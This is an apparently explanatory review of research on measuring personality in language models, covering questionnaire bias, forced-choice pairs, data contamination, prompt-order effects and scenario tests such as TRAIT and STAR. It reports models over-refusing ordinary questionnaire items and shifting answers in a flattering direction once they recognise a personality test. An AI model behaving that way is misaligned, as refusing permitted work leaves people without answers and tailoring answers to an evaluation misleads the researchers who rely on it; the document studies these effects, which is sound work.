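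The distortion probably arises because models recognise a personality test when they see several items together. When the researchers showed the models five random items and asked where the items came from, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality test more than 90% of the time. PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 did so only about half the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey shifted its answers to a single item about as much as showing it five items without the hint. In Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, suggests that the models, which nobody had taught to answer personality surveys, absorbed the behaviour from human text and from the final stage of training, which rewards answers that people prefer.

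The experiment doesn't show which of the two scores is more accurate. GPT-4's single-item scores are mostly near 3, which noncommittal answers would also produce. A chatbot trained to be patient and helpful may well deserve a high score for agreeableness. A recent model's profile is also only partly flattering. Sakai and colleagues measured GPT-5's neuroticism at 2.11 against a human average of 3.04, and its openness at 4.69 against 3.98, but its extraversion was 3.10, slightly below the human 3.18. Salecha and colleagues do show that an agreeableness score means little unless the researcher also reports how many items the model saw at once.

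### Why a balanced test does not remove it

Reverse-keyed items are the standard defence against response bias, but they offer much less protection against social desirability. A model that gives socially desirable answers about agreeableness will agree with "I love to help others" and disagree with "I insult people". This moves its forward and reverse means apart, as a real increase in the trait would, so the formulas count the flattery as part of the trait. Suppose the model with means of 4.2 and 3.6 shifts every answer 0.5 points in the flattering direction. The means become 4.7 and 3.1, and the estimated trait rises from 3.3 to 3.8, while the estimated bias stays at 0.9.

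Meyer and colleagues found bias in both directions, while Salecha and colleagues found a shift in one, because they measured different things. Meyer and colleagues analysed differences between models. A flattering tendency that all models share adds nothing to those differences, because it raises every model's trait estimate by a similar amount. Their main test also put each item in a separate chat, the condition in which Salecha and colleagues' models gave their least flattering answers.

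Salecha and colleagues tested whether agreement alone could explain their result by rewriting the questionnaire so that every item was reverse-keyed. If GPT-4 had only agreed more as the batches grew, the shift should have reversed. Instead it kept its direction and shrank from about 0.8 points to 0.37. With only forward-keyed items it was 0.76. If the two biases simply added together, the usual mix of forward and reverse-keyed items should have produced a shift between 0.37 and 0.76, but it produced 0.81. The negations in the rewritten items may have weakened the effect by themselves.

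### Choosing between equally attractive statements

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tried a different defence by making the model compare two equally desirable statements. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of 100 statements from 1 to 9. Both models' ratings of a separate set of 100 adjectives correlated .95 with human ratings, so it was reasonable to use them in place of human raters. An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs in which the two statements measured different traits but had almost the same desirability. For example, "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" both scored 9.00, while "Get back at others" and "Shirk my duties" both scored 1.03. The model being tested rates which statement in each pair describes it better, and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 7.

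Nine models played 50 invented people with known trait levels. They answered once after being told to be honest and once after being told to make the best possible impression. When the models rated 60 statements one at a time, the second instruction moved all five traits in the desirable direction in all nine models, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. When they answered the same statements in pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant.

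The scoring is more complicated than taking an average. If a researcher simply counted which trait won each pair, every point for one trait would be a point lost for another, and no respondent could score high on all five. Okada and colleagues instead assumed that each statement has an attraction μ that depends on the respondent's trait level and on how strongly the statement reflects that trait. The answer then depends on the difference between the two:

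$$\eta = \frac{\mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{left}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The higher η is, the more strongly the respondent should prefer the statement on the right. A statistical program estimates the five trait levels that best explain the 30 answers.

Traits estimated from the pairs matched the invented people's traits less well than ordinary ratings did, although most of the correlations stayed above .50. Okada and colleagues acknowledge that part of this loss may be because the pairs give 30 answers instead of 60. They therefore recommend the pairs for evaluations where there is an incentive to give favorable answers, and ordinary ratings for checking how well a model portrays a described person when instructed to answer honestly.

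Because of this formula, the format can also miss a real improvement across all five traits. Suppose an assistant becomes more agreeable, conscientious, extraverted and open, and less neurotic, all by the same amount. Both statements in a matched pair then become more attractive or less attractive together, and if they reflect their traits about equally strongly, the difference between them hardly changes. A developer who wants to know whether a new version is both kinder and more careful than the last would need another test.

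The experiment also used models that were playing characters and had been told to fake their answers, so it doesn't show how much the pairs would change the scores of a default assistant that hasn't been told to make a good impression. The format also doesn't remove every response effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a warning from survey research that forced choice may replace one response effect with another. One obvious candidate is a preference for the statement on the left, which Okada and colleagues guarded against by randomising which statement appeared there.

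### Items the model has seen before

The most popular inventories have been on the internet for decades, together with their scoring keys. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested how well 21 models knew four of them, including the BFI-44. The results for the BFI-44 varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
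|---|---|---|
| Fill in the missing keyword of an item | 36% correct | 82% correct |
| Name the trait an item measures (F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1) | .98 | 1.00 |
| Give the points each answer earns | off by 0.31 points | off by 0.07 points |
| Choose the answer that produces a given score | off by 0.35 points | no errors |

A model can match "talkative" to extraversion using only ordinary English, without having memorised the questionnaire, especially when the prompt lists the five traits, as this one did. Filling in a missing keyword is better evidence of memorisation, since many words would fit "I see myself as someone who is ___". The researchers also asked for the exact text of each item, but several models paraphrased or refused on copyright grounds. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's replies were so far from the originals that its result is weak evidence of what it remembers.

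The last task shows that a model could produce almost any profile on request, but not that it aims for a particular profile when nobody asks for one. Still, a model that can tell which answer counts as conscientious can give the desirable answer, even without remembering the exact words of the item. When Salecha and colleagues paraphrased their items, the shift toward desirable answers was about as large as before. Rewording a famous questionnaire is therefore a weak safeguard if the new items still make the trait obvious.

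Exposure to a questionnaire in training data may make a model's answers look more coherent. Meyer and colleagues found less response bias on the personality scales than on the risk measures, and suggest this is because training data contain more about personality tests and how people answer them.

### Option order and wording

A model's score can also depend on details that a human respondent would barely notice. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) gave three prompts from earlier studies to ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2. One prompt listed lettered options after the statement, another listed numbered options before it, and the third asked for a number from 1 to 5. The researchers then repeated the test with the options or the scale in reverse order. For each model, they compared scores on five traits across six pairs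 of prompts, which made 30 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant in 29 of the 30 for ChatGPT and in 19 to 26 for the Llama models.

The published scores are good evidence that the prompt changes a model's answers, but they probably overstate how much it would change correctly scored traits. ChatGPT's openness was 4.48 with the first prompt, 3.32 with the second and 2.57 with the third, and its neuroticism also fell, from 4.27 to 3.20 to 2.52. In one condition, Llama 2 13B scored exactly 4 on every neuroticism item, although nearly half of those items are reverse-keyed. The scores appear to be averages of raw answers, without the reverse-keyed items flipped, so a preference for one option doesn't cancel out.

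Researchers disagree about how much the presentation of a questionnaire affects models' scores. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that models' scores were volatile when the wording of a scale changed, while people's scores stayed stable. According to *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), Huang and colleagues tested 2,500 combinations of instruction, item wording, language, answer labels and label order, and found the scores largely robust. Both results could hold if many individual answers change but the changes partly cancel out in the average. Researchers can't check this by testing only one prompt.

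Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, counted individual answers. They gave seven models a 120-item inventory with the options in three different orders, and again with the items in three different wordings. In one condition each item had its own prompt, and in the other the model answered all the items in one conversation. The table gives the percentage of items that received the same score all three times:

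| Model | Option order, separate prompts | Option order, one conversation | Item wording, separate prompts | Item wording, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12 | 59 | 72 | 60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 45 | 91 | 54 | 85 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24 | 43 | 28 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 26 | 55 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54 | 67 | 54 | 63 |

Some of the disagreement occurs even when order and wording stay the same. With separate prompts, GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer all three times to only 84% of the items, even when the researchers changed nothing and set randomness to zero. But most of the figures for separate prompts are far below 84%.

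### Earlier answers in the conversation

In most cases, models answered more consistently when the earlier questions and answers stayed in the prompt. Sandhan and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, here the earlier questions and answers. They also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with only the last few examples, and the more they kept, the closer its answers came to those from the full conversation.

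The extra consistency is hard to interpret because a model can produce it by imitating its earlier answers. To test how strong this imitation was, Sandhan and colleagues replaced every earlier answer in the conversation with the neutral option, "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", which the models had originally chosen only two or three times in 120 items. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo then chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it for every item.

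Sandhan and colleagues conclude that the GPT models answer partly from their own personality, while the other two rely on the conversation. The claim about the GPT models goes further than the evidence. Resisting a false pattern shows that something besides the pattern affects their answers, but that could be the content of the item, a learned idea of the desirable answer or a preference for certain letters. Grouping the items by trait markedly changed the profiles of the other two models, while the GPT models' profiles stayed much the same.

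The running conversation also changed the scores, most of all for the two GPT models. The researchers argue that scores from a running conversation are more accurate, based on a separate test in which models played 32 fictional characters whose traits people had rated. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average error fell from 6.94 to 6.45 when the model could see its earlier answers, while random answers gave 8.21. The gain is small and was measured on characters rather than the default assistant. Questionnaire studies should therefore report how many items the model could see at once, just as they report the model version.

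### Training a model to answer steadily

If a model's answers are unstable because it hasn't been trained to express a particular personality, further training might help. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, using 2,467 personal essays whose writers were labelled high or low on each Big Five trait. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and several small open-weight models on the essays, in some versions adding parts of the IPIP-NEO questionnaire. They then gave the models the questionnaire in three prompt formats, two of them from earlier studies. Fine-tuning reduced the variance of the answers by about 15 to 33%.

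The answers became steadier but not more accurate. Five traits that can each be high or low give 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possible profiles, so a model guessing at random would get a whole profile right about once in 32 attempts. The best fine-tuned models got 3 out of 32 right, and Gemma 7B had done as well before any fine-tuning. Versions of the models without safety training did no better, so safety training is unlikely to have been the obstacle.

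Matching a whole profile is a strict standard. A model that got each trait right 60% of the time, with independent errors, would match all five only about 8% of the time (0.6<sup>5</sup>), or in two or three of 32 cases. The result doesn't rule out a weak signal for single traits. In one case, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 got four traits right but labelled the writer an extravert, although the writer's actual label was low extraversion. The essay described a great night out and a longing for more, but the writer lived at home under close supervision. Rajput and colleagues conclude that free essays contain too few clues, and recommend training data that show how people respond in specific situations.

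The fall in variance may not be an improvement either, because some of it may come from models that answer alike whichever profile the prompt describes. The researchers calculated variance across the 32 profiles they told the models to portray, and a model should answer very differently as an anxious recluse than as a cheerful organiser.

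## Scenario tests with fixed answer options

Each item in a situational judgment test describes a realistic situation and offers a few possible actions, which the test's author has marked in advance as high or low on a trait. With a questionnaire item such as "tends to be quiet", by contrast, respondents must decide for themselves which situations to consider. Employers and professional schools use situational judgment tests to select applicants, and psychologists have adapted the format to measure personality.

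*Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) quotes an item from a German test of self-consciousness, a facet of neuroticism. In the scenario, you are giving a presentation to your department when two colleagues start laughing and whispering. You can check whether your clothes are in order, lose your train of thought and look at your notes, carry on, or ask the two if something was unclear. Only the first two answers earn a point.

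The item ends with "What would you do?", so respondents have to predict their own behaviour. If it ended with "What should you do?", it would test their judgment. Someone who knows it is best to carry on but would lose the thread would answer the two questions differently. Shy and confident people may well give the same answer to the "should" version.

In most scenario tests for language models, a user describes a situation and asks what to do, and the model recommends an action. This is a natural request to make of a chatbot, but it changes the question again, to something closer to what the user should do in that situation than to what the model would do in it.

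### From a statement to a scenario

Lee and colleagues built a test of this kind called TRAIT, which has 8,000 items. They began with 71 questionnaire statements, 44 from the BFI and 27 from a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. TRAIT therefore covers eight traits, five of which are the Big Five. One extraversion item developed like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire statement | "I'm outgoing and sociable" |
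| Narrower description | Prefers sociable hobbies to solitary ones |
| Scenario | The user takes walks to clear their mind, but now that friends come along, the walks are sociable instead of peaceful. What should the user do? |
| High options | Keep the walks social, or take a new friend to a mindfulness class |
| Low options | Walk alone, or take up a quiet hobby |

GPT-4 expanded the 71 statements into 1,600 descriptions, because a word such as "talkative" can refer to how much someone says or to how readily they start a conversation. For each description, the researchers drew 20 random situations from ATOMIC10×, a database of 6.45 million everyday events and their likely consequences, such as wanting to avoid someone after an argument. GPT-4 chose the five most relevant situations and wrote a scenario around each. It then added two high and two low options, so that an item could cover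 more than one way of showing the trait.

The walking item also shows a difficulty with the method. The user has already said that the walks were for clearing the mind, so walking alone is good advice. A model that recommends it scores low on extraversion, although it may only be responding to what the user wanted.

### Scoring an item

The researchers present each item twice. In the first order, A and C are the high-trait options and B and D are the low-trait options. The second order swaps the high and low positions. For each option, the researchers average the probabilities that the model assigns to its letter in the two orders, and they count the option with the highest average as the model's choice. The trait score is the percentage of items on which the model chooses a high-trait option.

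Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the walking item:

| Option | First order | Second order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the walks social (high) | A: .50 | B: .20 | .35 |
| Walk alone (low) | B: .30 | A: .60 | .45 |
| Mindfulness class (high) | C: .12 | D: .08 | .10 |
| Quiet hobby (low) | D: .08 | C: .12 | .10 |

Walking alone has the highest average, so the item counts as low. Using only the first order would have made it count as high, because this model tends to choose the letter A. Each letter stands for a high option once and a low option once, which protects the score against response bias towards one letter.

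The rule ignores the size of the lead, so an average of .45 against .35 counts as much as .95 against .02. The two high options can also split the probability between them. If they had averages of .30 and .25, and the low options .35 and .10, the item would count as low even though the model put more than half of its probability on the high options.

A score of 35 for extraversion means the model preferred a sociable option in 35% of the items. It isn't a percentile, and 50 isn't the human average. A person's score would also depend on the mix of scenarios, and TRAIT has no human sample to show what an outgoing person would score.

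### Checks on the items

To check the answer key, Lee and colleagues had two graduate students with a background in psychology judge whether options from 200 items were high or low on a trait. Their judgments matched the key 97.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4 therefore labelled its options well, but the check doesn't show that people high on a trait would choose the high options.

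The scenarios greatly reduced refusals. When eight models could answer freely, they refused 53.9% of the BFI items on average but only 3.1% of TRAIT's Big Five items. With multiple-choice answers, the rates were 30.8% and 0.0%. Models differed widely on the BFI. GPT-3.5 refused no items under any of three prompts, while Tulu 2 7B DPO, a small open-weight model, refused at least 95%. Still, researchers who use scenarios have much less need to tell a model to answer as if it were a person, because a question about weekend plans gives it little reason to reply that an AI has no personality.

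Lee and colleagues also describe TRAIT as more reliable than earlier tests. They measured how often an answer changed when they altered the instruction, the order of the options or the wording of the item. The table gives these percentages for the Big Five, and lower is better. Anthropic-Eval is a set of yes/no statements that a language model wrote.

| What changed | BFI | IPIP-NEO-300 | Anthropic-Eval | TRAIT |
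|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 37.2 | 44.5 | 27.2 | 31.6 |
| Option order | 62.0 | 62.3 | 36.7 | 33.5 |
| Wording of the item | 22.9 | 24.5 | 27.1 | 24.5 |
| Average | 40.7 | 43.8 | 30.3 | 29.8 |

TRAIT has the best average, but it leads Anthropic-Eval by only half a point. Paraphrasing changed slightly more answers on TRAIT than on the BFI. The BFI has only 44 items, so its figure has a margin of error of more than four points, and the two tests should be treated as equal on this measure. Most of TRAIT's advantage over the human questionnaires comes from its results on option order.

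Even there, a third of the answers switched between high and low when the options were reordered. Random answers would switch half the time. GPT-3.5 switched on 19% of items and Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on 50%. Averaging over two orders is therefore essential, and the published reliability may not apply to a test that uses only one.

### What instruction tuning changed

TRAIT's published scores describe models from 2023 and 2024, which their developers have since replaced, so they are no guide to current chatbots. They are still useful for comparing one model before and after training. Tulu 2 7B is the base model Llama 2 7B after instruction tuning on example conversations. Its developers then trained it further on pairs of replies, one marked as better, a step called preference tuning. The scores below are averages over three prompts, with GPT-4 added for comparison:

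| Trait | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 69.2 | 63.2 | 61.9 | 58.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 75.6 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 92.6 |
| Extraversion | 55.1 | 35.3 | 35.0 | 35.3 |
| Agreeableness | 53.2 | 76.0 | 75.4 | 85.5 |
| Neuroticism | 33.9 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 24.4 |

Nearly all of the change came with instruction tuning. Across nine models, the five tuned models also averaged higher than the four base models on agreeableness (78.3 against 66.7) and conscientiousness (91.0 against 81.7), and lower on extraversion (32.8 against 46.9) and openness (56.3 against 67.8). The Tulu series is cleaner evidence because the nine-model comparison mixes different model families.

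The training data may explain these results. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on TRAIT and used it to label the text in both tuning datasets. For seven of the eight traits, the instruction data contained more high examples if the score rose and more low examples if it fell. The preference data contained nearly equal numbers of high and low examples, which fits the small changes after preference tuning.

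The base model, which was not trained as an assistant, still preferred the conscientious option about three times out of four (75.6), perhaps because ordinary text often advises planning ahead. This shows how much the items themselves contribute to conscientiousness scores.

Persona prompts also still affect scores when the test uses scenarios. GPT-4's score averaged 95.7 with a short instruction to be high in extraversion and 3.2 with one to be low.

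### Five scenarios for one description

TRAIT has five scenarios for each description, so it can show whether a model applies the same preference in different situations. Models' preferences often varied between scenarios. For 53.1% of the extraversion descriptions and 51.9% of the agreeableness descriptions, models chose the high option in two or three of the five scenarios.

For example, in its answers to one extraversion description, GPT-4 recommended going to a busy dating event, but it also told one user to stay at home and work before a deadline instead of going to a show, and another to promote recycling at the office by email instead of a competition. A sensible adviser could give all three answers. The deadline scenario sets extraversion against conscientiousness, so a low extraversion score may reflect high conscientiousness.

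Lee and colleagues conclude that a model's personality depends heavily on the situation, as a person's does. The splits alone are weaker evidence than they seem. If a model chooses the high option with probability *p* in every scenario, independently of the description, the chance of a split of two to three or three to two is

$$10\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

For *p* = .35, roughly GPT-4's rate on extraversion, this gives 52%, close to the observed average. Five scenarios written for the same description thus seem to agree little more often than five extraversion scenarios picked at random. Some of the splits may also be noise, since swapping the options reversed many answers. Repeating each scenario with several wordings and option orders would show how much of the variation comes from the situation.

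Psychologists have a method for measuring this variation in people. *Standardized State Assessment* explains how to write hypothetical situations, measure a person's state in each, and analyse the results with statistical models, and it demonstrates the method on 238 people. In such a design, variation across situations is part of the result and is not averaged away.

Averaging many items into a single overall score makes up for much of the inconsistency between answers. TRAIT has about 1,000 items per trait, so if the answers were independent, a score of 35 would have a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with 21 points for a test with five items. A long test can therefore measure a model's average precisely without being much help in predicting its next recommendation.

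### Comparing advice with people's choices

TRAIT shows which option a model prefers but not whether people would prefer it too. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected choices from both models and people in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, using a test called STAR. STAR covers empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, which are narrower than the Big Five.

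STAR is explicitly about advice. The researchers rewrote questionnaire statements as policies for an adviser, so "I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that an upset person should try to see the other person's side. The original statement would be ambiguous for an adviser. If a user asks whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam, an empathetic adviser could put itself in the user's shoes or the friend's.

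After rewriting, 155 of the 260 statements remained. Gemini 3 wrote 16 scenarios for each, and every scenario included one action that followed the statement and one that opposed it. Three people then checked each scenario, and the researchers kept only the 2,262 that all three accepted. To test whether the checkers were paying attention, the researchers paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements. The rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%, and the mismatched pairs that passed happened to make sense.

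The 25 models wrote up to two sentences of advice instead of picking a letter, and an LLM judge decided which of the two prepared actions the advice recommended. This is much simpler than rating how empathetic a reply sounds, and the judge agreed with the researchers on all 100 replies they checked by hand. Each model answered every scenario 20 times. For comparison, ten people per scenario, from a pool of 550, said which action they thought preferable.

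The researchers call the share of choices that express the trait the trait-positive rate, and compare people and models by the difference:

$$\text{Gap}(s) = \left|\text{TPR}_{\text{human}}(s) - \text{TPR}_{\text{model}}(s)\right|$$

If five of ten people favour the assertive action in a scenario and a model recommends it all 20 times, the gap is 50 percentage points. Many models came close to this gap in scenarios where people were evenly divided. In these scenarios, models gave their most frequent recommendation more than 91% of the time on average.

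This comparison alone may understate how varied the models are, because one person might also give the same answer 20 times. The researchers therefore took one reply from each of ten models from different families, and the average agreement never fell below 83%, even where people were split. Most leading models recommended the same thing on these dilemmas, which is a problem for anyone hoping to tell assistants apart by their traits.

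In scenarios where at least 80% of people favoured the same action, some leading models chose the opposite action in 15 to 20% of cases. When the human majority was less than 90%, many models with fewer than 25 billion parameters did little better than chance at matching it.

In one of these scenarios, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the raters preferred to wait, but Grok 4 replied, "Book the trip now". In another, a manager is as frightened of layoffs as the team is. Nine out of ten raters preferred that the manager hide this fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it to build trust. Most raters lived in the United States or Britain, so the consensus may partly reflect views in those countries. It still gives the scores a reference point that TRAIT lacks.

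### Self-ratings and recommendations in STAR

Taubenfeld and colleagues also had the models rate the rewritten statements from 1 to 7 and compared these ratings with the advice. To avoid scenarios with an obviously better answer, they used only those in which fewer than 70% of people agreed on an answer. All 25 models rated themselves below 4 on impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

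These two results don't necessarily contradict each other. A rating below 4 means rejecting impulsiveness as a general policy, while the scenarios are close calls in which waiting has a downside. A cautious person could give that rating and still choose to act in most of the scenarios. The midpoint of the rating scale also isn't directly comparable to a rate of 50%.

The ranking of the models is better evidence because it doesn't depend on where the midpoint of either scale is. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't express it more in their advice. The researchers also compared statements within a single model and found that, for several traits, the model made fewer recommendations matching the statements it endorsed more strongly. They interpret this as the lack of a reliable relation rather than a stable reversal.

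This is a demanding test of self-report because both measures came from the same statement and both concerned advice. The disagreement therefore can't be due to the two tests defining empathy differently. But the models' similarity may have contributed to it, since small errors can easily change the order of respondents who hardly differ on one measure.

### Item response theory

In TRAIT and STAR, each item is a choice between the high and low ends of one trait. In *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025), each item instead has six options, one for each trait in HEXACO. HEXACO is an alternative to the Big Five that adds honesty-humility and defines agreeableness and emotional traits differently. Experts wrote 20 police scenarios, and GPT-4.1 produced variants that differed in urgency, danger and other features.

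In one scenario, an officer backs into a mailbox and nobody sees it. In the honesty-humility option, the officer reports the damage because hiding it would be unfair. In the emotionality option, the officer reports it anxiously, and in the conscientiousness option, the officer follows the rules and documents the details. In the extraversion option, the officer knocks on the owner's door to talk. Several options involve the same action and differ mainly in the feelings or reasons behind it, so choosing between them partly means choosing a self-description, even though the test is set up as a behavioural one.

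The researchers analysed the answers with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the respondents' traits and the properties of the items at the same time. In a simple average, every item counts equally. Here an item has more influence if it separates respondents well. For persona *p*, scenario *j* and option *k*, the probability of choosing the option is

$$P(Y_{pj}=k)=\frac{\exp\left(\alpha_{jk}+a_j\,\theta_{p,d(k)}\right)}{\sum_{k'=1}^{6}\exp\left(\alpha_{jk'}+a_j\,\theta_{p,d(k')}\right)}$$

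The symbol θ<sub>p,d(k)</sub> is the persona's level on the trait that option *k* represents. The intercept α<sub>jk</sub> is the option's general appeal, which is high for an action that almost anyone would choose. The discrimination *a<sub>j</sub>* determines how strongly traits affect the choice in scenario *j*. The model is multidimensional because it estimates six trait levels together.

Suppose all six options are equally appealing, and a persona has an agreeableness of 1 and 0 on everything else. If the scenario's discrimination is 0.5, the persona chooses the agreeable option with probability e<sup>0.5</sup>/(e<sup>0.5</sup> + 5) = .25, not far above the .17 expected by chance. With a discrimination of 1.6, about the average in this test, the probability is .50, and with 3 it is .80. A scenario with a discrimination of 0.5 reveals little about the persona, and a test author could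 replace it.

The format has the same limitation as Okada and colleagues' paired statements. If all six trait levels rise by the same amount, the answer probabilities don't change, so a persona high on every trait and one low on every trait would answer alike.

### What the police personas showed

The respondents were fictional police officers, with demographic details, a personality type and background drawn from police memoirs. A language model played each officer, and most of the analyses used Google's small Gemma 3 4B. The researchers collected about four million answers and fitted the formula to a sample of 250 officers and 150 scenarios. Discrimination was above 1 for 76% of the scenarios.

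Differences between personas accounted for only 3.75% of the variance in the answers, and the scenario for 38.9%. The exact shares are hard to interpret because the six options have no natural numerical order, but the persona's share was greater than chance would produce (p = .002) and much smaller than the scenario's. Yost and colleagues argue that the remaining 57.3% isn't just noise, since repeated answers to one item rarely tied. Some of it probably comes from particular combinations of persona and scenario, such as an officer who is bold in emergencies but timid with supervisors.

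Trait scores from repeated runs with the same personas and scenarios agreed closely, with intraclass correlations from .87 to .99, where 1 means perfect agreement. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that new wordings would give the same scores. In the detailed analysis, five of the six estimated traits predicted the choice of the matching option. That is a modest result, because the researchers had estimated the traits from such choices.

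Yost and colleagues found more independent evidence in two benchmarks. Agreeableness in the scenarios correlated .70 with results on one of them, EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, compared with .51 for agreeableness on a HEXACO questionnaire. Trait scores from the scenarios and the questionnaire correlated only about .25 to .35. Yost and colleagues regard this as typical evidence of convergent validity, but it is far below the .60 that Serapio-García and colleagues required between two questionnaires. All of this evidence concerns officers the models portrayed, not the default assistant.

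### When the better answer is obvious

A model may choose the high option because it can identify what a good answer looks like. The 97.5% agreement on TRAIT's key makes this more plausible, since a capable model can probably identify the high option if two students almost always can. For conscientiousness and agreeableness, the high option is also often the better advice.

TRAIT scores correlate suspiciously well with general ability. Lee and colleagues compared a few models' scores on TRAIT and on standard capability benchmarks, and some correlations with agreeableness and conscientiousness exceeded .9. They take this as evidence that personality scores have predictive power in models, as they do in people. It could equally mean that more capable models are better at picking the sensible answer. With so few models, most of them either strong and tuned or weak and untuned, the data can't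 separate the effect of ability from that of training.

Li and colleagues cite studies of people in which situational judgment tests were less vulnerable than questionnaires to social desirability and deliberate faking. That advantage probably depends on how well the scenario hides the trait being measured, so it may be smaller for a model trained on a lot of text about personality tests.

STAR offers a more direct remedy. If ten people split evenly between two actions, neither is obviously the respectable one, and a model's preference is less likely to come from knowing the right answer. A test author can collect these votes before testing any model. However, the remaining scenarios are all close calls, so the scores are less informative about everyday requests, where one answer is often better.

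### Whether advice expresses the adviser's trait

The advice a model chooses may not reflect its own traits. A shy doctor may tell a lonely patient to join a club because the doctor considers that good care. Similarly, a model that tells a user to skip a party may be neither introverted nor conscientious in any other respect. Neuroticism is the hardest trait to measure this way, since an adviser can't directly show a tendency to worry by recommending one of four plans.

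Taubenfeld and colleagues respond by claiming only to measure a disposition to give certain advice. They removed statements that had no sensible counterpart in advice, such as sweating when anxious or being able to spot a liar. This disposition is worth measuring because advice is a large part of what assistants do, and a chatbot that habitually steers people towards confrontation affects them whether or not it has a confrontational character. However, a STAR score for impulsiveness shouldn't be read as a forecast of how hastily the model edits files. Liu and colleagues' finding that a model's profile changes between first-person choices and tasks supports the same caution.

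Fixed options also prevent assistants from declining to choose, which they do very often. In early trials of STAR, most models frequently answered that both actions were possible, so the final prompt forbade them to recommend both or neither. The researchers argue that a user can make the same demand, and that models often have a preference even when they give a non-committal answer. Forcing a choice is reasonable if the aim is to find that preference. But users who don't insist on a choice will get the hedged answer, which may be more characteristic of the model.

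### Trying model-written items on people

Language models wrote most of the items in all three tests, and a plausible scenario isn't necessarily a good measure. Li and colleagues tested how well scenarios written by GPT-4 measure personality in people. They gave 443 Chinese adults 40 unedited scenarios, eight for each of five facets, along with the matching scales of an established questionnaire, the NEO-PI-R. Eighty of the adults took the scenario test again two weeks later.

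| Facet | Trait | Alpha | Correlation after two weeks | Correlation with questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consciousness | Neuroticism | .75 | .58 | .68 |
| Gregariousness | Extraversion | .84 | .77 | .67 |
| Openness to ideas | Openness | .70 | .41 | .48 |
| Compliance | Agreeableness | .57 | .52 | .36 |
| Self-discipline | Conscientiousness | .61 | .65 | .44 |

The first two scales worked well, and all five alphas were at least as high as those published for a German test written by psychologists, although that test had 22 items per facet. The compliance scale worked less well. Its scenarios correlated .36 with the compliance questionnaire and .39 with the questionnaires for gregariousness and openness to ideas, so it is doubtful that they measured compliance in particular. The questionnaire may be part of the problem, since its alpha for compliance was only .58.

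Scenario scores also correlated less strongly with other outcomes than questionnaire scores did. Self-consciousness correlated .25 with depression when measured with scenarios and .41 when measured with the questionnaire. Part of that difference may arise because the depression measure was also a questionnaire, and people tend to use rating scales consistently.

The quality of the items depended on the prompt and the randomness setting. A panel of seven doctoral students judged whether each scenario was necessary for measuring self-consciousness. On an index that is 0 when half the panel says yes and 1 when everyone does, scenarios from a simple prompt scored .14, while those from a prompt that defined the facet and gave precise instructions scored .76. When the randomness setting was slightly too high, GPT-4 marked three of an item's four options as high instead of two. If unnoticed, such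 a mistake would distort every score that used the item.

The panel also found nearly half of the translated German items unsuitable for China. In one, a guest asked to give an impromptu birthday speech can simply decline, which the raters considered unrealistic where refusing may embarrass the host. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in TRAIT, whose English scenarios reflect the perspectives GPT-4 learned.

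None of the tests for models has had a comparable trial. TRAIT relies on the two students' judgments of 200 items. A psychologist and a patrol officer reviewed 30 of the police scenarios and rated their realism at 3.83 out of 5 on average, while a GPT judge gave them 5.00, so a model's approval is a poor substitute for an expert's. STAR has far more human data, but its raters chose the preferable action, and the researchers compared those choices with the models' advice, not with the raters' own personalities.

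Testing the items on people would not be enough to show that they can distinguish between models. An item can separate shy from outgoing people very well and still be useless for comparing assistants if they all recommend the same option. Papers that introduce scenario tests for models therefore also need to report how much each item's answers differ between models, as psychologists do for people.

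## Rating a model's free-text replies to scenarios

In a scenario rating, the model replies in its own words instead of picking an option, so people or LLM judges can also rate how it writes to the user and what it checks along the way. Free-text replies are closer to how people use chatbots, but the score also depends on the rater.

### From a situation to a score

The tester starts by writing scenarios that allow a trait to show without demanding it. For conscientiousness, a good scenario is an ordinary task with a problem in it that a careful helper would notice. For example, a user arranging a Saturday lunch for 14 people pastes in a list of names and dietary needs and asks for an email to the caterer, who closes at five, but the list has only 13 names. "Check this list very carefully" would be a poor scenario, since any capable model will follow the instruction.

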